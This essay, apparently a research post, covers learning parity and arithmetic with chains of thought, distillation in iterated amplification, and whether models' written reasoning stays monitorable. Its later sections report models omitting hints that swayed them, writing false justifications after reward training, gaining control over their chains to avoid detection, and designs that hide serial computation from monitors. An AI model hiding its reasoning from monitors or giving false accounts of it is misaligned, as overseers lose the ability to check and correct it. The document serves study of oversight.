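In the subset parity problem, a model receives a row of bits and must determine whether the number of 1s in a certain subset is odd or even. The subset is the same for every row, but the model has to learn which bits belong to it.

Suppose there are 64 bits and the subset contains 32. A guess that includes 31 of the right bits and misses the last gives the correct answer on exactly half of all inputs, the same as random guessing. A guess with none of the right bits scores equally well, so the score gives training no signal about which guess is closer to the subset.

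Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, bound the part of the gradient that depends on the subset. Averaged over all inputs, its variance is at most F²/N, where F limits the size of the model's own gradient and N is the number of possible subsets. Here N is about 1.8 × 10^18, so the useful part of the gradient is typically less than a billionth of F, and tiny calculation errors can hide it.

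Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving systems of equations, can find the subset from roughly as many examples as there are bits, so the answers contain enough information. The difficulty is specific to learning from averaged gradients. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, note that the negative result does not cover stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time and can learn parities from specially designed starting weights. Their own transformers started from ordinary weights and learned nothing about the 32-bit problem in over two million training steps.

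### Parity with intermediate steps

The same transformers learned the 32-bit problem easily when the training data included intermediate results. Wies and colleagues pair up the bits in the subset, give the parity of each pair, then combine those parities in pairs until one is left. A subset of 32 bits has 31 such results, and the last is the answer.

Each result depends on only two earlier values. The first is the parity of one of the 2,016 possible pairs among 64 bits, and the right pair is easy to identify from examples. If bits are written as +1 and −1, the parity of a pair is the product of its bits. For the right pair, this product times the correct result is always +1, so the total over 100,000 examples is 100,000. For any other pair, the +1s and −1s nearly cancel, leaving a total of a few hundred.

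Kim and Suzuki use this difference to prove that a one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single large gradient step. Their network has the operation for computing the parity of two bits built in, so it only has to learn which positions to combine.

The proof uses teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier results during training instead of its own. After training, the model uses its own results, but Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates.

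Kim and Suzuki also trained one-layer transformers on 64-bit inputs in four ways. For a subset of 32 bits, the results were:

| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare only the final answer with the correct one | Stays at chance |
| Compare every step, while the model builds on its own earlier steps | Some steps improve, but the answer stays at chance |
| The same, but blank out later steps until the earlier ones carry information | Solves the task, one level at a time |
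| Compare every step, with teacher forcing | Solves the task |

The model trained only on final answers applied its layer 31 times, once for each intermediate result, so it had enough serial depth. It still learned nothing, and using several different layers did not help.

Wies and colleagues extend the positive result from parity to every problem in P. They use the output of every gate in a circuit that solves the problem as a training target. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one token at a time, can then learn the task with a polynomial number of updates. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, P contains problems that no polynomial-time method can learn from answers alone. The method requires someone to supply the gate values, but in iterated amplification, the answers to sub-questions can serve as the intermediate targets.

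### How many examples a chain saves

In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) study how the number of examples a learner needs depends on the length of the chain. In their setup, an unknown function writes T tokens one after another, and the last is the answer. The learner knows only that the function belongs to a given class. They measure the size of the class by its VC dimension, D, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label with 0s and 1s in every possible way.

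The learner may need a number of examples proportional to D × T if it sees only the answers, but a number proportional to D × log T is enough if it also sees the chains. Each chain shows the same function applied T times, each time to a known input. Without the chain, the learner has to allow for up to 2^T possible texts between question and answer, and the logarithm of that number gives the factor T.

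This saving depends on using the same function at every step, as a transformer does when it writes a chain. In an earlier framework by Malach, each step had its own function, and the number of examples needed grew linearly with T even when the learner saw the chains.

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) prove in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that when training includes the chains and D is finite, the number of examples needed does not have to grow with T. When training uses answers alone, the number can grow at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class. Chains help little in this respect if the rate is already constant, so their benefit depends on the task. According to *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026), Li has since determined the optimal number of examples.

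Chains can also make learning much faster when the number of examples is not the obstacle. Joshi and colleagues consider a function that writes a 1 if a weighted sum of the last d bits reaches a threshold, and a 0 otherwise. About d² examples showing only the final answers are enough to determine its behaviour, however long the chain is. But no polynomial-time method can learn the function from such examples if certain shallow circuits are hard to learn, which follows from common cryptographic assumptions such as the difficulty of breaking RSA. If the examples include the chains, each token gives a linear inequality for the weights, and a standard algorithm can solve them together.

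They also construct a class that can represent any program, in which the number of examples needed depends mainly on the program's length and hardly on how long it runs. This would suit amplification well, because H may split questions and combine answers by a fairly short set of rules, even if those rules produce a tree with 88,573 nodes. But the theorems assume that one function in the class generated all the data without error, whereas people make mistakes and may split the same question differently on different days.

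### Three training signals for an amplified system

A developer who wants a model to match an amplified system can train it on final answers, train it on whole written trees, or reward correct answers without constraining the chain of thought. The table compares these options for a 40-layer model and the 121-node tree, which takes 6,530 tokens to write out, including call and return marks.

| Training signal | Data needed | Layers in sequence at run time |
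|---|---|---|
| Question and final answer | Answers from the amplified system | 40 for a one-token answer |
| The full written tree | All sub-questions, answers and working | About 261,000 |
| Reward for a correct answer | Questions and a way to check answers | 40 for each token the model chooses to write |

Training on final answers is the original form of distillation. It requires the least data per question, but it can fail in two ways. If the task has no shallow procedure, no suitable weights exist. If it has one, as parity does, training may still not find that procedure. Moving from easy questions to hard ones, as amplification does, helps only with the second problem.

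The written tree addresses both difficulties. The amplified system already produces all the sub-questions and answers, so a developer only has to store them. Each tree then provides 121 worked steps instead of one answer, and the model can use the whole length of the chain when it runs.

However, the transcript has to be complete. If H reads three answers and works out how they fit together without writing down the reasoning, the model has to do that work in one forward pass. The model also learns H's inefficient ways of splitting questions along with the good ones, and has less freedom to find a better procedure.

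Training with reward can let the model work out its own steps, and nobody has to write a chain for it. The model writes several chains for a question, a program or person checks the answers, and training makes the chains that led to correct answers more likely. The model may find a shorter method or learn to check its own work.

But a reward for the final answer gives very little information about the thousands of tokens before it. It contains no more information than the correct answer, so the hardness results for learning from answers apply to it too. In subset parity, a model that guesses earns the reward half the time, whatever it writes beforehand. In a task with many possible answers, it may almost never succeed. If it has to get 20 choices right and guesses each correctly half the time, only about one attempt in a million earns a reward.

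Reward therefore works best if the model already writes a useful chain now and then. Language models often do, because their training text contains many worked solutions. A developer could also train first on written trees and then use reward to improve the chains.

### Removing the chain by deleting steps

Once a model has learned from a chain, it may no longer need to write all of it. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) train a model to write its steps, and then they gradually remove those steps from the training data. For 12 × 34, the chain contains the partial products 48 and 360, with their digits in reverse order. The training data first includes the whole chain, then leaves out its first token, then its first two, and so on until the answer directly follows the question.

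Each deletion makes the task suddenly harder and can destabilise training. Deng and colleagues therefore restart the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, after each deletion. They also occasionally delete a few tokens ahead of schedule to make the change more gradual. Removing either measure, or deleting tokens twice as fast, made the model perform worse.

With this method, GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters, learned to multiply long numbers without writing the partial products. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

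| Digits in each number | Tokens in the full chain | With the chain | Trained on answers only | After gradual deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 100 | 29 | 100 |
| 5 | 74 | 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 7 | 148 | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| 9 | 246 | 100 | 0 | 99 |

For nine-digit numbers, the models in the last two columns have the same architecture and output equally few tokens, but the one trained on answers alone always fails and the other almost always succeeds. The network evidently had enough layers, but training on answers alone didn't find the right weights. Removing the chain also made the model about 11 times faster.

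This is consistent with the limits on one forward pass, because multiplication is in TC0. The model also uses more than one pass. It writes the product of two nine-digit numbers, which has up to 18 digits, one digit at a time from the lowest, so the answer itself works as a short chain of thought.

Deng and colleagues could not remove the whole chain for 11-digit multiplication. Accuracy fell to zero when no steps remained, but a model that still wrote some of them got over 70% of the answers right and ran four times as fast as one that wrote the full chain. The TC0 bound cannot explain this failure, since multiplication is in TC0 for numbers of any length. A small network may have too little capacity for the longer calculation, or the training method may not find a way to do it.

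On GSM8K, the set of school word problems, much less of the benefit survived:

| Model | With the chain | Trained on answers only | After gradual deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41 | 13 | 30 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44 | 17 | 35 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74 | 28 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 38 | 51 |

Mistral kept 13 of the 30 percentage points that chain of thought added, while Phi-3 kept only 3 of 46. Solving word problems is probably harder to build into the weights than multiplication because each problem needs its own sequence of steps, whereas multiplication always follows the same procedure.

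Neither task needs more depth than constant-depth circuits can supply, even as inputs get longer. For tasks such as circuit evaluation, no schedule that deletes all the chain-of-thought tokens could work at every input length unless TC0 equals P. Partial deletion could still train a model to compute the lowest levels of a tree internally and write out only the top ones.

### Replacing written steps with repeated layers

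A model can also keep its serial depth while writing fewer tokens if it runs the same layers several times before writing each one. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, October 2026) works out the exact trade-off between loops and tokens for simulated Turing machines. It starts from a chain of thought that writes one token for each step of an intermediate machine. The new model runs one shared block of layers L times to carry out L of these steps, then writes only the last result. With L = 3, for example, it writes the states at steps 6, 9 and 12 and computes those in between internally.

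Repeating the block L times per token makes both the chain and the stretch of text the model attends to L times shorter. The number of passes through the block and the total amount of stored data stay the same. Suppose a Turing machine uses 10,000 cells of memory and the model repeats its block 100 times per token. Ignoring constant factors, the model can simulate t steps of the machine with t tokens instead of 100t, and attend to 100 positions instead of 10,000, but it still needs 100t passes through the block.

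The construction assumes the input is already arranged in a particular way in the model's memory, and does not count the work of putting it there. The number of repetitions also cannot grow faster than a certain power of the machine's memory. Zhou and Lu ran no experiments and do not claim that training would find these weights.

They suspect that it would be difficult with many repetitions. Ordinary training on text gives the model a target only when it writes a token, so most intermediate states would have no target. The parity results make this plausible. *SIM-CoT* (2025), which trains models to reason in hidden vectors, found that giving the hidden steps separate targets makes training more stable. Other methods of this kind use only the final answer or a whole trajectory as the target.

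A developer might train a model on written chains of thought first and replace them later. sevdeawesome quotes a suggestion that the first very useful AI systems may learn from intermediate text, even if developers later remove it by distillation or replace it with a less transparent form of recurrence.

### Reasoned conclusions and checkable answers

Training a language model on its own reasoned conclusions can be seen as amplification and distillation. The model writes a chain of thought, which usually leads to a better answer than it could give immediately, and is then trained to give that answer directly. If a language model is a rough simulation of a human writer, this closely resembles Christiano's proposal. Critics can therefore use it to test the proposal by checking whether the gains stop after a few rounds or the model starts to behave badly.

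If the model keeps only the conclusions, it has to produce them within one forward pass. It can still make progress if it writes a chain again in the next round, because each step can draw on better immediate answers.

Developers of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 from 2024, mainly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model tries to solve mathematics or programming problems, and a program checks its answers against known solutions or runs its code. In the simplest version, developers keep the chains that led to correct answers and train the model on them. The model learns to write better chains that reach answers more directly, without the long search it needed before, but it doesn't learn to do without a chain.

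The two approaches differ most in where the training signal comes from. In amplification, the target is H's answer, which is only as good as H's reasoning and the answers H received. With verifiable rewards, a wrong answer fails the test however convincing the chain looks. This prevents errors from building up over the rounds, but it works only for questions whose answers somebody can check.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, has asked why companies rely on such rewards if amplification could in principle raise a model's abilities without limit. It seems to him that language models don't reason well enough for it, even after training on nearly everything people have written. He wonders whether the problem is the models, human reasoning, or reasoning itself. If the problem is human reasoning, even HCH would not have worked.

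One reply is that thinking cannot make up for missing evidence. However long a tree of people discusses next month's weather, small errors in today's measurements will still ruin the forecast. Running an experiment also often takes much less work than deducing its result. Testing a program supplies a little of this evidence, because it can reveal a mistake that the model would have missed every time it reread its work.

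Another reply is that reward training already does much of what amplification was meant to do, since the model spends a long time finding an answer and then learns to find it faster. For this to work, the model needs good instincts about which lines of thought to pursue, because there are far too many possible chains to search blindly. Human text and checkable problems may provide such instincts up to roughly the human level and somewhat beyond, but it is uncertain how much further the method can go.

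The companies' preference is only weak evidence that amplification fails. Mathematics and programming offer many problems that a computer can check easily, so reward would be the obvious choice there even if amplification worked. Christiano and colleagues designed amplification for questions that have no such check, such as those about economic policy. A developer could combine the two by having an amplified system judge the model's answers to those questions and basing the reward on its judgments, but any mistakes in those judgments would then affect the reward.

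## Whether the written steps can still be overseen

In iterated amplification, H works only with text H can read. At any node of the 121-node tree, H sees one question and three short answers, and can judge how they fit together without following the rest of the tree. A model that writes the tree into one chain produces much the same sentences, so a person could still check them node by node. But this check is of little use unless the model's computation actually depends on those sentences and they mean what they appear to mean.

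### Counting the steps between readable points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much serial work a model can do out of sight. They treat a whole run of the model as one large circuit. A model that writes 1,000 tokens becomes 1,000 copies of the same network, with each copy's output wired to the inputs of all later copies. They then mark the nodes that a person can read, which in an ordinary language model are the prompt and the written tokens. Each readable node u is some function f^u of earlier readable nodes, and

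opaque serial depth = the maximum of Depth(f^u) over all readable nodes u.

Depth again means the depth of the shallowest polynomial-size circuit, so opaque serial depth is the longest chain of dependent steps between one readable point and the next.

Nobody knows a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead count the steps in the network as its designers built it, which gives an upper bound. An addition or multiplication of two numbers costs one step, and so does a function of one number, such as relu. A sum of four numbers costs two steps. Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

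| Part of the network | Operations on the longest path | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply by a weight, apply relu | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add four products, apply relu | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add four products | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The total depth is 9. Units in the same layer compute in parallel, so doubling the width to eight units would raise the depth only to 11, while adding a third hidden layer of four units would raise it to 13.

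The bound for the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 comes from the same kind of count. Of its 26 layers, 22 attend only to the latest 512 tokens and take 169 steps each. The other four attend to the whole text of T tokens and take 151 + 2 log₂ T steps each. Reading in the token, the final normalisation and the output add another 48. At the maximum text length, the total is the 4,490 steps mentioned earlier. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that computes such bounds in seconds, though its bounds are about 28% higher because it misses some shortcuts that a person would find.

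If the smaller Gemma wrote out the 121-node tree in 6,530 tokens, the whole chain could contain about 29 million sequential steps, but no more than 4,474 of them could come between one token and the next. Most of those steps are additions inside large sums, so 4,474 of them amount to far fewer steps of reasoning. In the path-finding experiments, even GPT-5.4 could follow only seven links before it wrote anything.

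Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that copies of a model that communicate only in text have the same opaque serial depth as one copy writing alone. The measure is therefore the same for a tree of calls as for a flattened chain.

When a model writes one chain, each answer may draw on anything earlier in it, as the planted shortcuts in Yang and colleagues' experiments showed, whereas an answer from a separate call can draw only on the text in that call. A person who checks one step of a chain sees a question and an answer, but not everything that led to the answer.

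### Designs that write less

How much computation a model does between readable points depends heavily on its architecture. The table gives the growth rates from Brown-Cohen and colleagues for L layers, vectors of length D and T tokens, and an example with 40 layers and vectors of length 4,096. The example leaves out constant factors and treats every token as a reasoning token, so it shows only how fast each figure grows.

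| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a written chain | L × (log T + log D) | 880 | 920 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 12,768 | 25,056 |
| Transformer with a continuous latent chain | L × T × (log T + log D) | 901,120 | 1,884,160 |

A recurrent network passes a hidden vector from each token to the next, so a path of serial computation can run through all T tokens and all L layers without passing through any text. A continuous latent chain feeds the last vector back into the first layer, so the path goes through all the layers again for each "thought". If a model can store vectors in a lasting memory and read them back in later conversations, the numbers of layers, tokens and thoughts in one conversation no longer limit the path's length.

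The rate for recurrent networks is too pessimistic for some newer designs. Redwood Research notes that Mamba, a recurrent architecture, has an equivalent parallel form, which makes it only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. Looped transformers, which repeat some of their layers before producing each token, can fall anywhere between the extremes. Repeating the whole pass k times multiplies the depth by k.

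*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. OpenAI stated that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but the models in between may have been shallower than GPT-4, and Redwood Research thinks Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

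Small looped models give mixed evidence on whether extra loops make a chain less informative. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two of them with four, six and eight loops per token. Under stress tests, a monitor that read only the chain did worse with more loops on questions about logic, science and engineering, but about equally well on five other tasks.

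### A model that revises whole blocks of text

DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of tokens all at once and then revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current draft and one vector per position. That vector is an average over the possible tokens at the position, weighted by how likely the model considers each of them. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated its opaque serial depth with and without the assumption that a person can read what passes between revisions:

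| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable Gemma 4 model | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate state readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate state unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The highest figure is a worst case. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would reduce the bound to about a third.

To test which assumption is right, Engels and colleagues kept only the candidate tokens with a probability above 3% and made the rest uninformative. The model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming, so its performance did not depend on the discarded information. They then examined the remaining candidates in 800 responses to ordinary user prompts. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85% of the candidates matched or resembled the final token at the same or a nearby position.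 The vectors therefore consist mostly of readable guesses at the finished text.

A reader can see every draft and still not know how the model got from one to the next. When Engels and colleagues asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told the model to answer before explaining, it first drafted 9. It then filled in the explanation below and changed the answer to 8. In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the number, used it to work out later terms, and replaced it only at the end, so the finished text lacked a step that the calculation needed.

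These cases did not make DiffusionGemma noticeably harder to monitor overall. Engels and colleagues tested monitorability, or how well a monitor can infer facts about a model's behaviour from what it writes, and found that DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were similar. However, most of the outputs were several blocks long, and the model writes blocks in order. Within a single long block, more of the reasoning could be left out of the final text.

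### A rule that developers can apply before training

Engels and colleagues had to experiment on a finished model to decide what was readable. Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule that a developer can apply from the design and training plan alone. A token counts as readable under these conditions:

- The model originally learned to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as text, code or images.
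- Later changes do not add vectors or new symbols that lack such a meaning.
- Nobody modifies the model to treat the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.
- Training does not send gradients back through the token, as it would through a hidden layer.

By this rule, DiffusionGemma has a high opaque serial depth regardless of the experimental results, because a weighted average of tokens is not a token. Redwood Research thinks decoding such vectors is useful but doubts that it can fully replace a written chain of thought, especially in larger models.

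Sheffield and colleagues also change the circuit, allowing at most 10^26 gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit values. One gate can therefore replace several elementary operations, which lowers the bound for the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 4,490 to 1,954. Since the model is the same, the difference comes from the method, and figures from the two methods are not comparable.

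By the new count, no open model that writes its reasoning has a depth above 17,000. Redwood Research estimates that depth grows with roughly the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth would double only every three to four years. A latent chain of 1,000 thoughts would multiply depth by 1,000 at once.

The count can also overstate what a model can do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets 12,200 steps from a normalisation procedure that repeatedly rescales just 16 numbers. That procedure cannot support elaborate reasoning, and Redwood Research calls the high figure a flaw in the definition.

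A more important limitation for amplification is that the rule deliberately ignores most later training. A chain still counts as readable even if reinforcement learning has made it incomprehensible. Opaque serial depth also stays the same when a model learns to do written steps internally, as in Deng and colleagues' experiments with gradual deletion. A distilled model could thus do the lower levels of a decomposition tree internally with no increase in its opaque serial depth. The measure is an upper bound on the serial work a model can do unseen, so it doesn't show how much the model actually does.

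### Whether the words carry their usual meaning

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a reason to expect that tokens mean what they appear to mean, which is that a model first learns to predict human text and does this best by using words as people do. Reinforcement learning on final answers adds a different incentive, because it rewards the chain only for helping the model reach the right answer. They considered this second influence much weaker in the models of early 2026, but warned that much more of this training could change that.

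Researchers can test whether a model relies only on the ordinary meaning of its written steps by replacing them with a paraphrase and letting the model continue. If it does, it should perform about as well as before. A drop in performance suggests that the exact wording carried something else, although unfamiliar phrasing can also lower performance by itself.

Even a chain of thought in plain English may not be what produced the answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared an ordinary chain with two ways of splitting a question. The model either wrote the sub-questions and their answers in a single context or answered each sub-question in a separate one. The researchers then cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the answer probably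 did not depend on the reasoning.

By these measures, reasoning in separate contexts was the most faithful, though less accurate than an ordinary chain. This supports the original idea behind amplification, since an isolated sub-answer leaves less room for influences that the text does not mention. But the experiment predates reasoning models, so it is weak evidence of how large the difference is today.

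Later tests found that reasoning models often omit from their written steps something that influenced their answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), researchers at Anthropic in 2025 gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. After the researchers rewarded wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

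These percentages probably make the chains look less faithful than they are. Exame also reports that Zaman and Srivastava argued in a 2026 paper that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

Following a hint also takes hardly any serial work, so the model doesn't need to write it down. The argument from depth applies only to tasks that need more serial work than one forward pass can do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which models needed a chain of thought to do the tasks well and had difficulty hiding the relevant reasoning from a monitor.

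### The decline in 2026

In March 2026, monitoring the written steps still looked like a fairly stable safeguard. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were poor at changing how they reasoned when told to. A chain of thought is better evidence of what a model is doing when the model cannot easily control it.

Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* described tests with chains of about 1,000 tokens, in which GPT-5.5 Thinking changed its reasoning as instructed 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

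OpenAI noted that most of these findings came from tests that instructed the model to avoid detection, and that it saw no evidence of reasoning concealed inside unrelated text. Astra also broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But Astra was also harder to monitor in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to its system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was harder still to monitor through its chain of thought in some tests, according to OpenAI's own summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi).

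Architecture explains only part of the trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that initial training that makes models better at predicting text also lets them do more without a chain, as do some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over its chain. OpenAI calls measures of these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better tend to do more without a chain.

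These findings narrow the argument from architecture but don't refute it. A transformer that communicates only through tokens must still pass any sufficiently long serial computation through them. Redwood Research expects many of the most worrying tasks, such as developing and revising a long plan, to need that much serial work. But the design guarantees only that information passes through the tokens, not that a reader will understand it. As models improve, tasks that once required written steps may fit into a single forward pass.

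A readable chain does not always help the reader. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of simulated tasks in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain. The published account does not give the number of records or explain why the checker missed more with the chain, and models from the same family may share blind spots. Other studies have found that a chain reveals problems that the actions alone do not. Still, the result is a reason for caution about replacing short sub-answers with one long explanation, because a plausible explanation can distract from the step that needs checking.

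Korbak and colleagues called monitorability fragile in 2025 and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Some lost monitorability may be recoverable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards chains for being informative about the model's own output. In all three models tested, this stage improved monitorability after other training had made the chains less informative. The method needs no labelled examples. It also needs no monitor, so it avoids training the model directly against the system meant to watch it. However, a chain can be informative about an answer without revealing how the model reached it, and H would need to know both to judge a step.
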